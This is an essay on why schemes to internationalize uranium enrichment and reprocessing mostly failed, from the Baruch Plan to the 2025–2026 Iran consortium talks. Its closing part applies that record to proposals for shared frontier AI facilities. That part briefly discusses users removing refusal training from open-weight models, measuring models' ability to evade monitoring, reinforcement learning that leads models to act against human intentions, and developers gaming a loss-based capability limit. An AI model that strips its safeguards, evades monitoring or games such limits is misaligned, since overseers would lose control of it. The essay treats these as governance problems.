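The idea of a shared plant returned in spring 2025, during negotiations between Iran and the second Trump administration. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at talks in Oman on 11 May. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States denied that the two sides had discussed a joint venture at those talks. On 31 May, however, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff sent Iran a written proposal for a consortium. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) attributes the idea to Oman.

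The table compares the two versions as officials described them to Iran International's sources, Axios and the New York Times, in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025).

| Question | Iranian version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Where would the centrifuges stand? | In Iran | Not stated, but Washington wanted them outside Iran |
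| Who would take part? | Iran, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, possibly with the United States | Possibly the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Turkey |
| Could Iran enrich on its own? | Iran would enrich to low levels and export the product to its partners | Only at low levels, until it began to receive the promised benefits |
| Who would watch? | Foreign overseers on site | The partners, the IAEA and the United States |

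Neither government said publicly who would supply the centrifuges or who would know how they worked. Nephew and Clawson described several possible arrangements, such as Iran hosting a plant without access to its technology, or converting imported ore and leaving enrichment to a partner abroad. It was also unclear whether Saudi Arabia and the Emirates wanted to join.

The talks continued because Witkoff was vague about the site. A senior Iranian official said Iran might consider a consortium on its territory but one abroad was "doomed to fail", according to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025). Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf, which would let Iran say it was still enriching and Washington say the plant was not on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands,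 Kish or Qeshm.

Putting the plant on an Iranian island would have changed less than the wording suggested, because Iran could have seized it there, as it could at Natanz. The plant would at least have been easier to watch, and to bomb, than Iran's underground plants. Using a foreign island would have removed the risk of seizure but left Iran dependent on another host country.

Iran also had practical reasons to object. Closing its plants would leave hundreds of scientists idle while the consortium took shape, and officials feared that the best of them would emigrate. Iran wanted the United States to lift all its sanctions, but Witkoff did not specify in his text which ones it would lift. On 4 June Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that a halt to enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question", as Sinaiee (2025) reports in *Island vibes?*. Nine days later Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear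 sites, and the United States joined in.

### War and the dispute over custody

The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not establish how much survived or where it was. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, starting a war that a ceasefire largely halted on 8 April. Air strikes have destroyed the above-ground plant and the power supply at Natanz, according to Iran Watch, so a consortium could no longer take over a working plant there.

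The 2026 talks have centred on Iran's existing enriched uranium and on whether Iran may enrich at all. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reports that Israel said Trump had promised that the enriched material would be removed, but Iran's state news agency replied in June that this was not on the table. The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed that month required Iran at minimum to dilute the uranium, according to American officials cited in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Under a leaked text reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes*, the dilution would take place in Iran.

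Diluting its uranium at home would let Iran keep it while making it much less dangerous. By the standard formula, producing enough 90 per cent uranium for a bomb takes roughly 70 SWU from material at 60 per cent, compared with 1,500 SWU from material at 3.4 per cent. But Iran could reverse the dilution if it still had enough working centrifuges, and inspectors would need access to confirm that it had diluted everything. Sending the uranium abroad would remove both problems but would deprive Iran of its main bargaining asset.

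The memorandum allowed 60 days for a full agreement, but the talks had made too little progress by the 17 August deadline. Reports of Iran's position then changed from month to month. In September unnamed sources said Iran had offered both to dilute the HEU and to transfer it to a third party (Harisi, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026). On 20 October Mohsen Rezaei, the new secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Pakistan's army chief that the material would stay in Iran (Iranian state television, cited in EconoTimes' *Iran Says Enriched Nuclear Material Will Stay Inside the Country*, 2026). On 31 October i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) described a draft with China and Russia as guarantors.

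Tehran again rejected a transfer of its highly enriched uranium in November. The Foreign Ministry said on 9 November that a transfer was not on the agenda, according to Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026). Two days later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Rezaei as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so. Russia had been one of the most likely custodians. On 15 November the ministry's spokesman said Iran did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

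The reports of a possible transfer relied on unnamed sources, whereas Iranian officials refused publicly. Iran may have been more flexible in private, but it has not publicly committed to transferring the uranium.

By December the two governments also disagreed about sequencing. According to Higashi's *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (2026), Washington wanted one comprehensive deal that would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, readmit inspectors and dispose of the HEU, while Tehran wanted to proceed in steps. In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi said that the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks on those demands. He added that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

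## Why most of the proposals failed and a few lasted

The table compares nine cases. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan count as one case because they shared a basic design. Eurochemic and Eurodif are listed separately because the two companies worked differently.

| Case | What members would share | What they would give up | Who already had the technology | Who stood to gain most | Outcome |
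|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous plants and materials | National enrichment, plutonium production and, eventually, bombs | United States | The United States at first, other countries once it had disarmed | No agreement |
| Atoms for Peace pool, 1953 | Donated fissile material | Whatever each donor chose | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Countries that wanted reactors | The IAEA exists, but the pool never worked |
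| Eurochemic, 1957 | A reprocessing plant and its know-how | Money | France, and Britain outside the company | Members new to reprocessing | Reprocessed fuel from 1966 to 1974, then closed |
| Urenco, 1970 | Centrifuge plants, research and know-how | Separate commercial centrifuge enrichment | All three partners | All three partners | Still operating and expanding |
| Eurodif, 1973 | The cost and output of an enrichment plant | Money | France | France, and partners that needed fuel | Supplied fuel for decades, but none to Iran |
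| Talks of 1975–1987 | Reprocessing centres, plutonium stores, supply rules | Some control over plutonium or exports | The main nuclear exporters and Japan | Countries with small nuclear programmes | No shared plant or store |
| Fuel cycle centres, 2003–2011 | Enrichment plants or their output | In some schemes, national enrichment and reprocessing | A few supplier countries | Suppliers, and customers without plants | One new company, at Angarsk |
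| IAEA LEU Bank, 2006 | A reserve of reactor fuel | Donors gave money; customers accept safeguards | Existing suppliers | Countries with a few reactors | Full since 2019, with no known customer |
| Consortium for Iran, 2005–2026 | An enrichment plant, in Iran or abroad | Iran's separate national programme, wholly or partly | Iran, Russia and the Urenco countries | Iran or its opponents, depending on the site | No plant |

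No country in any of these cases handed a working enrichment or reprocessing plant to an international body. Six explanations for the failures recur in the literature, and each fits some cases well and others badly.

### Rivalry, transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that wants to be sure it does not. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but not so much that the rival would do better to attack or arm itself (the security requirement).

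Let τ be the probability that monitors detect an attempt to arm within a given period. The state will keep the agreement only if

δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. W − V is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than after being caught. S is the joint benefit of keeping the agreement, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. The inequality therefore sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the rival also learns more from closer monitoring about where and how to strike. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

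Coe and Vaynman did not study the Baruch Plan, but of the nine cases it fits their theory best. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. In the late 1940s, American war planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they had so little intelligence. A survey of Soviet uranium, followed by foreign engineers working in Soviet plants, would have given them some of the intelligence they lacked. Moscow had reason to fear an attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

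The same worry persisted after the plan ended. In a 1951 estimate quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1957 the Soviet Union rejected a proposal to halt the production of fissile material under inspection.

The model predicts that without the security problem, rivals would always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before verification matters. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union barely were. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, and many American officials expected to stay ahead in one. The two accounts are compatible because, in the model's terms, both governments saw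 little benefit in an agreement, so S was small and the monitoring needed to sustain a deal was correspondingly strict.

In 1946, the consultants proposed a ban on national mines and plants, which was one way to make monitoring easier. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have done something similar between the world wars by banning motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but only at a heavy cost to their economies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call this a general dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*, since governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

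The trade-off explains very little about the fuel cycle centres proposed after 2003, because most of the intended customers had no enrichment plant to inspect and few secrets at stake. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be fairly mild for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are large, few in number and slow to produce material. They use this to explain why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of centrifuge plants but not of military bases. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026 on Iran's nuclear sites, other governments may consider the risk of opening such plants to inspectors more serious than Coe and Vaynman did.

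### Unequal terms

Unequal terms are a much better explanation for those later centres, and above all for the schemes that divided countries into suppliers and customers. Yudin observed in 2010 that almost all the proposals had come from existing or potential suppliers. In June 2009 several members of the IAEA's board blocked ElBaradei's request to proceed with two fuel banks. He concluded that no scheme would succeed if it "smacks of inequality or dependency".

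The LEU Bank is a rough test, because its terms changed while the basic idea stayed the same. The Nuclear Threat Initiative first intended it for countries with no enrichment plants. According to *The Contribution of Multilateral Nuclear Approaches* (2012), a University of Tokyo review, that condition was dropped because Non-Aligned countries sharply criticized it, and the board then approved the Bank with no votes against. Legal rights were only part of the concern. *Strengthening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime in the 21st Century* (Neame, 2010) found that many developing countries also feared losing the economic and technological benefits of a home industry.

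Eurodif kept its technology from its partners, yet it far outlasted Eurochemic, which shared its process with every member. Governments will evidently accept an unequal arrangement if they want the product and trust the host country. They object more to inequality as a general rule than to inequality in a bilateral deal, such as the one the United Arab Emirates accepted.

### The fuel market and the growth that never came

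Germany's plan for an enrichment plant on IAEA-administered land let partners keep the right to enrich at home and barred any of them from holding a majority. Its failure is therefore easier to explain by the market than by unequal terms. Glaser calculated in 2009 that existing and planned enrichment plants could fuel about 520 gigawatts of reactors. The IAEA's forecasts implied that between 420 and 680 gigawatts would need enriched fuel by 2030, so there was little or no room for new plants. About 80 per cent of the world's nuclear power came from countries that had their own enrichment plants or belonged to Urenco or Eurodif. South Korea and Ukraine were the only large users of enriched fuel outside this group.

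Urenco's founders built their own enrichment plants even though they could buy from the United States, because they wanted a European source. Glaser estimated that even if domestic enrichment cost four times the market price, it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of a country's nuclear electricity. Reliable foreign fuel removes one justification for a national plant, but the extra cost alone will not deter a government that has another.

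Mistaken forecasts as an explanation best fit the regional reprocessing centres of the 1970s, because most of the centres' expected customers never appeared. The University of Tokyo review likewise attributes the lack of follow-up to fading fears of a plutonium economy. The explanation fits the LEU Bank worst. The board approved the bank three months before the Fukushima accident cast doubt on the expected growth of nuclear power, and the IAEA completed it anyway. Urenco also survived the glut of enrichment capacity in the 1980s and 1990s, although diluted uranium from Russian warheads made the glut worse.

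### Hosts and know-how

The power of the host state matters most in the Iranian case, where each side feared what the other's preferred host might do. Even without such distrust, finding a host acceptable to everyone is hard because few countries meet all the conditions listed in the University of Tokyo review. These include political stability, good relations with neighbours, no territorial disputes, access to ports, nuclear experience and a willingness to give the site extraterritorial status.

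A government outside the scheme can also veto it. When Russia offered in 2001 to store or reprocess other countries' used fuel, the United States withheld its consent for fuel of American origin. According to the review, the United States had consent rights over about 80 per cent of the world's used fuel.

Urenco is the clearest exception. Its partners have hosted plants for decades, and none has seized one. They were allies who did not expect a seizure, which suggests that a host's power to seize a plant is an obstacle mainly when the partners already distrust each other.

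The sixth explanation, that partnership spreads know-how, is most persuasive for Eurochemic, which trained people who could then run competing national plants. It is least persuasive for Urenco, which kept operating after the most damaging leak of enrichment technology in history. Most later proposals now rely on black-box centrifuges, which partners can use without access to the technology inside, so the fear of leaks has influenced the design of these proposals more than it has caused them to fail.

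Glaser notes that the supplier of a black-box centrifuge can conceal the rotor and bearings, but the operator can easily work out the machine's speed, its feed rate and how much enrichment it performs. Over time the operator also learns how to run a modern plant. But he also found that countries usually took 15 to 20 years to develop centrifuges, and that outside help seemed to shorten the research by only a few years. Those years would still matter a great deal to a government in a hurry, as Pakistan's was. The companies that make the machines also have little wish to equip new competitors, and black boxes don't change that.

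The cases suggest that a scheme's chances depended less on its design than on what it required of the governments whose consent it needed. Urenco's partners trusted one another, and each gained a share in a larger business. The LEU Bank needed a modest sum from donors and very little from customers. This pattern is troubling because a scheme that requires little of governments may also do little to restrain them.

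### Three meanings of success

A shared scheme can succeed in being set up, in lasting, or in reducing proliferation. Eurochemic certainly succeeded only in being set up. Urenco and the LEU Bank were set up and have lasted, although the Bank has been open for only seven years. The IAEA has lasted almost seventy years, but as an inspectorate rather than the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed.

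Present evidence does not show that Urenco reduced proliferation overall. Without Urenco, three separate national companies might have lost less to Khan, but no partner country could have vetoed German exports. The leak to Khan is documented, while German and Dutch restraint has likely causes other than Urenco.

The LEU Bank has done no comparable harm, but nobody has shown that it led any government to forgo enrichment either.

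### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to tell six explanations apart, especially when several apply to the same case. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that even the well-documented episode of 1946 is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise drawing lessons from how officials reasoned and reacted at the time instead of relying on the final result.

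The cases are also not independent, so one early decision can affect several cases in the table. The idea of a fuel bank carried over from the talks of the 1970s to the proposals of the 2000s. Iran's distrust of foreign plants comes partly from Eurodif, and its first centrifuges descended from designs stolen from Urenco's Dutch partner.

A different selection of cases could lead to different conclusions. The University of Tokyo review lists six proposals from the mid-1990s to 2001 for storing or disposing of used fuel internationally, and all six failed. Opposition within the proposed host country, which hardly figures in the nine cases, helped defeat one of the six. When a company planned a repository in Western Australia, the state parliament made it illegal to dispose of foreign high-level waste there without its specific approval.

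The most serious gap in the evidence is that a government persuaded by a shared scheme not to build an enrichment plant looks the same as one that never wanted a plant. Researchers can count failed negotiations much more easily than governments that were dissuaded, so the record may make internationalization look less useful than it has been.

### The case for trying again

The strongest argument for internationalization is that the present division of the world into suppliers and customers may not last. Glaser points out that the tools and skills needed to make centrifuges are spreading through ordinary industry. The division will therefore last only if the customers broadly support it. Denying them the technology may work for a time, but it gives them no reason to stop trying to get it.

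Nuclear disarmament would make the problem more urgent. If every country gave up its bombs, only those with enrichment or reprocessing plants could rebuild an arsenal fairly quickly. A fuel bank would not remove that advantage, because some countries would still host the plants that supply it. Glaser therefore thinks a disarming world would need plants that several countries own and run as equals. Since few new plants are needed, he argues that governments should concentrate on converting existing ones.

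Scheinman, writing for the Arms Control Association, suggests that a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons would be a significant step towards equal treatment. Another proposal in the University of Tokyo review would have countries place their plants in restricted zones under uniform long-term leases from an international association. The countries would keep their rights under Article IV but agree to exercise them only on those terms.

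There is also some evidence that careful design can ease the conflict between transparency and security. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two governments later agreed on a narrower system, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in nuclear and conventional forces among the conditions that might have made agreement possible in 1946, and disarmament would at least bring nuclear parity closer.

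Sceptics reply that companies and governments that own plants have little incentive to give up control of them. Glaser concedes this and writes that it is "hard to see how this would change". Since 2022 the United States and several of its allies have instead paid for more enrichment capacity of their own. Disarmament would also make cheating more valuable. Coe and Vaynman reason that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters more when nobody else has any. For the same reason, a country that seized a shared plant on its territory would gain more in a disarmed world. An international inspectorate could help only if both sides trusted it, but the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

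A government could misuse a national plant just as easily, with no foreign partners on site to raise the alarm, so these objections do not favour national plants. They do suggest that a world giving up nuclear weapons could badly need internationalization and still fail to get it. Scheinman thinks that countries without nuclear weapons are unlikely to renounce enrichment while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The nuclear powers are also unlikely to give up their last weapons while other countries could build bombs in a few months. Baruch and Gromyko faced much the same question of who should go first.

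Glaser's more modest suggestion is to put every existing and planned enrichment plant under IAEA safeguards, including those in countries with nuclear weapons. No plant would have to change owners, but the inspections would cost money. When he wrote in 2009, the United States and France were planning to offer their new plants for inspection, but he expected the agency to inspect very few of them, if any, because of its limited budget.

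## Shared facilities for dangerous AI: the proposals and the nuclear record

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments share the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the facilities that produce them. Many of these proposals draw openly on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record.

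Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialized chips in a data centre to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it and, with enough chips, run the model. The sharing proposals concern the most capable models, known as frontier models. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the risks of AI include loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

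### The proposals

The most demanding proposals would allow only one international project to train frontier models. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project, a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human abilities). Member states would support it jointly and ban advanced AI development outside it. Like the consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, they did not address whether governments would agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the idea of the Authority in 2024. In Hatz's summary, they argued that new technologies may need controls as broad as those of 1946, but acknowledged how much sovereignty governments would lose.

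Guerreschi, an activist who convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024, wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent grave misuse of AI and the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He lists prominent people who have spoken of the Baruch Plan as a model, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Speaking favourably of the plan in a podcast does not amount to agreeing to hand a laboratory to an international owner. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, which would limit a shared project to building lesser systems.

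A joint research laboratory would require much less from governments. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety research, while companies continued to build their own models. They warned that companies might not grant enough access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from where they were most needed.

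Europeans have since proposed a "CERN for AI" with broader aims. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) treats it as a question of who owns and governs Europe's AI infrastructure, and for whose benefit. A Nobel laureate also called for a European centre that summer, according to *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), from the Italian news aggregator Zazoom. Such a centre could reduce Europe's dependence on foreign developers, but it would have the same limitation as Eurochemic, because it would add another frontier project unless its members also gave something up.

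In a consortium of allied states, members would keep their own AI industries and coordinate their rules. O'Keefe proposed one in 2024, called "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and together withhold essential inputs, especially chips, from countries that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that clubs of advanced states could deepen the divide between haves and have-nots, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

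Guaranteed access is the AI counterpart of a fuel bank. Ho and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that lacked them. They compared it to the IAEA's fuel bank and to the far more demanding Atomic Development Authority. They thought access might encourage states to join a wider system of control. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closer to a bargain with states that abstain, because it combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and a share of the benefits.

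| Proposal | Who would own or run it | Where the work would be done | What would be restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Member states jointly | A secure joint project | All advanced AI development outside the project |
| AI Safety Project (2023) | An international research body | A joint laboratory using companies' models | Nothing, though companies would have to share access |
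| European CERN for AI (2026) | European institutions | Europe | Nothing outside the centre |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | National developers under national regulators | Members' own data centres | Frontier development at home and chip supplies to outsiders |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | A public-private partnership | Site left open | Possibly some uses of the models it distributed |
| NPT+ (2024) | A limited group of states | Their own facilities | The spread of advanced AI, and some uses of it |

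None of these proposals resembles the international store Eisenhower had in mind. A government can keep a copy of the model weights it deposits, which it cannot do with plutonium.

In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, called for slowing or limiting the growth of AI capabilities. They proposed doing this through rules for separate developers rather than a shared facility. A project with a monopoly would need a similar limit, because governments would have to define what everyone else could not build.

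### Is there a scarce input to own?

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to the uranium that the 1946 consultants wanted the Authority to control first. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz discusses, point out that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Governments were already using control over the chip supply as leverage by 2023. Ho and colleagues noted that year that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. Baker, also cited by Hatz, argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

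Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and the number needed for a given result keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips when a treaty was signed would take 100 six years later. The separative work needed to make a bomb's worth of HEU does not fall at a comparable rate. To keep the same model out of national hands, an international owner of data centres would have to take over smaller and smaller ones, most of which would be doing ordinary business.

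Training methods can also change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed developers would keep advancing by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Developers were turning instead to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's figures later supported his account of that period. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

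Pretraining therefore matters again, which strengthens the case for controlling large data centres. But an agency that had monitored only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The consultants were wrong about how scarce uranium was, but their case for owning enrichment plants still held because enrichment remained indispensable. It is much less certain that any one step in AI development will remain indispensable.

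### Where to draw the line

The consultants of 1946 expected their line between safe and dangerous activities to move. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a movable line for AI, based on how capable a model is. Its chief scientist had prepared for this proposal a week earlier with *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In that paper, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's figures.

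Suppose a test text contains N tokens, the words or parts of words that a model handles one at a time, and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. The loss and the perplexity are

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity and lower loss.

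OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, whereas Baruch had insisted in 1946 that penalties could not be left until later.

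Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains these drawbacks with figures.

- Loss measures only pretraining. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
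- A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and could escape the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

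Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the time gained to look for better training methods. They would then be ready to advance faster once the limit loosened.

Perplexity lacks the common standard of measurement that enrichment has. Two competent laboratories testing the same uranium sample will agree on how enriched it is. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. An inspector could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but would need access to each model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and a developer could still deliberately worsen the result.

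Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which, as Kaplan acknowledges, combined loss with other measurements. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, calling perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

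Kaplan would also track models' capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers, but an inspector would need to see much more of a company's work to check them. Pachocki hesitated to publish even OpenAI's perplexity figures because they showed competitors where the company stood. Governments would face the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, probably more severely.

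### Safeguards that users can remove

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and usually train them to refuse dangerous requests. This training looks like the denaturing proposed in 1946. How well the comparison holds depends on how hard the safeguard is to undo.

Diluting uranium with uranium-238 works fairly well because reversing it takes an enrichment plant. Teaching a model to refuse is a much weaker barrier because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. A user who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, as researchers have repeatedly done at little cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to dilution, because the user would have to find that material and teach it to the model. But doing so would take only data and some chips, with no plant for inspectors to look for.

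Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for the release of trained weights. A country uses up reactor fuel and has to come back for more, but it can use weights indefinitely and pass on copies. This creates a problem for guaranteed access. If the supplier keeps the weights and lets customers send questions to its computers, it can cut them off, as France was able to do with Iran's share of Eurodif's output. If it hands over the weights, the customer's supply is more secure than any fuel bank could make it, but the supplier can never withdraw the model or restore its safeguards.

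### Theft

Even with the centrifuge designs that Khan took, Pakistan needed several years to produce highly enriched uranium. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have a finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Stolen training methods are more like centrifuge designs. They take longer to exploit, but they also let the thief build later models, while stolen weights become outdated.

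Methods may not stay secret. In a 2022 study that Hatz summarizes, Ord examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. He therefore argued against postponing safety research until powerful AI was almost ready.

A shared facility would be easier to guard than several national ones, but it would hold every member's best work and admit staff from all of them. Urenco's cooperation exposed German designs to Khan in the same way. An AI project could use the black-box arrangement by letting most researchers use a model only through a restricted connection and allowing very few to copy the weights. That would protect the weights better than the ideas, which researchers would remember after they left.

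### What the host could seize

The 1946 consultants counted on a government needing a year or more after seizing a plant to build a militarily useful number of bombs. There would be no such delay with an AI facility, because a government that seized a data centre holding a trained model could use the model at once.

Members of an AI project could recreate the strategic balance of 1946 by each holding a copy of the weights. The host would then gain no model that its partners lacked, although it might have more chips to run the model on. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and if the project broke up, several governments would be left with the same powerful model. In a 2022 analysis of technology races that Hatz cites, Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

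Members could instead divide control between countries, as Glaser's Princeton group suggested for Iran. They could put the chips in one country and encrypt the weights with keys divided among the others, so that the host could not start the model alone. This would work only if the host could not extract the weights while the model ran, which the partners might find hard to verify on the host's territory.

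Partners could also threaten to disable the site. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by keeping their AI infrastructure open to attack. A shared facility would be a visible target, but the threat would be useless once the host had copied the weights elsewhere.

### Where the analogy fails

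Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan but also listed ways in which it is a poor guide. They noted that private companies develop most AI, and expected this to remain true whatever governments did. In 1946 the American government could have transferred its own plants to the Authority, whereas today it would have to buy, license or coerce companies. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by a Stanford index. Urenco shows that private shareholders can own part of a sensitive business supervised by a committee of governments. But it had state-backed partners from the start, and nobody had to take a profitable industry away from its owners.

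AI is also already widely used in the economy. The consultants could reserve the dangerous part of atomic power for the Authority because there was hardly any atomic power to take over. A monopoly on frontier training would affect products that companies and their customers depend on, and each time the line between dangerous and safe AI moved, the project would take over more of these products or release more to the market.

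Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops giving a country an advantage, which is the most troubling difference from nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, so it can accept a limit without becoming much less safe. With AI, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating could keep growing, and monitoring would have to become more reliable to deter it.

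Unlike AI, bombs and power plants do not adapt to their surroundings. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what the negotiators of 1946 were trying to prevent. AI accidents are harder to picture, and governments may have to act before a disaster has shown the need. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed. The second judgement looks weaker after several years of chip export controls.

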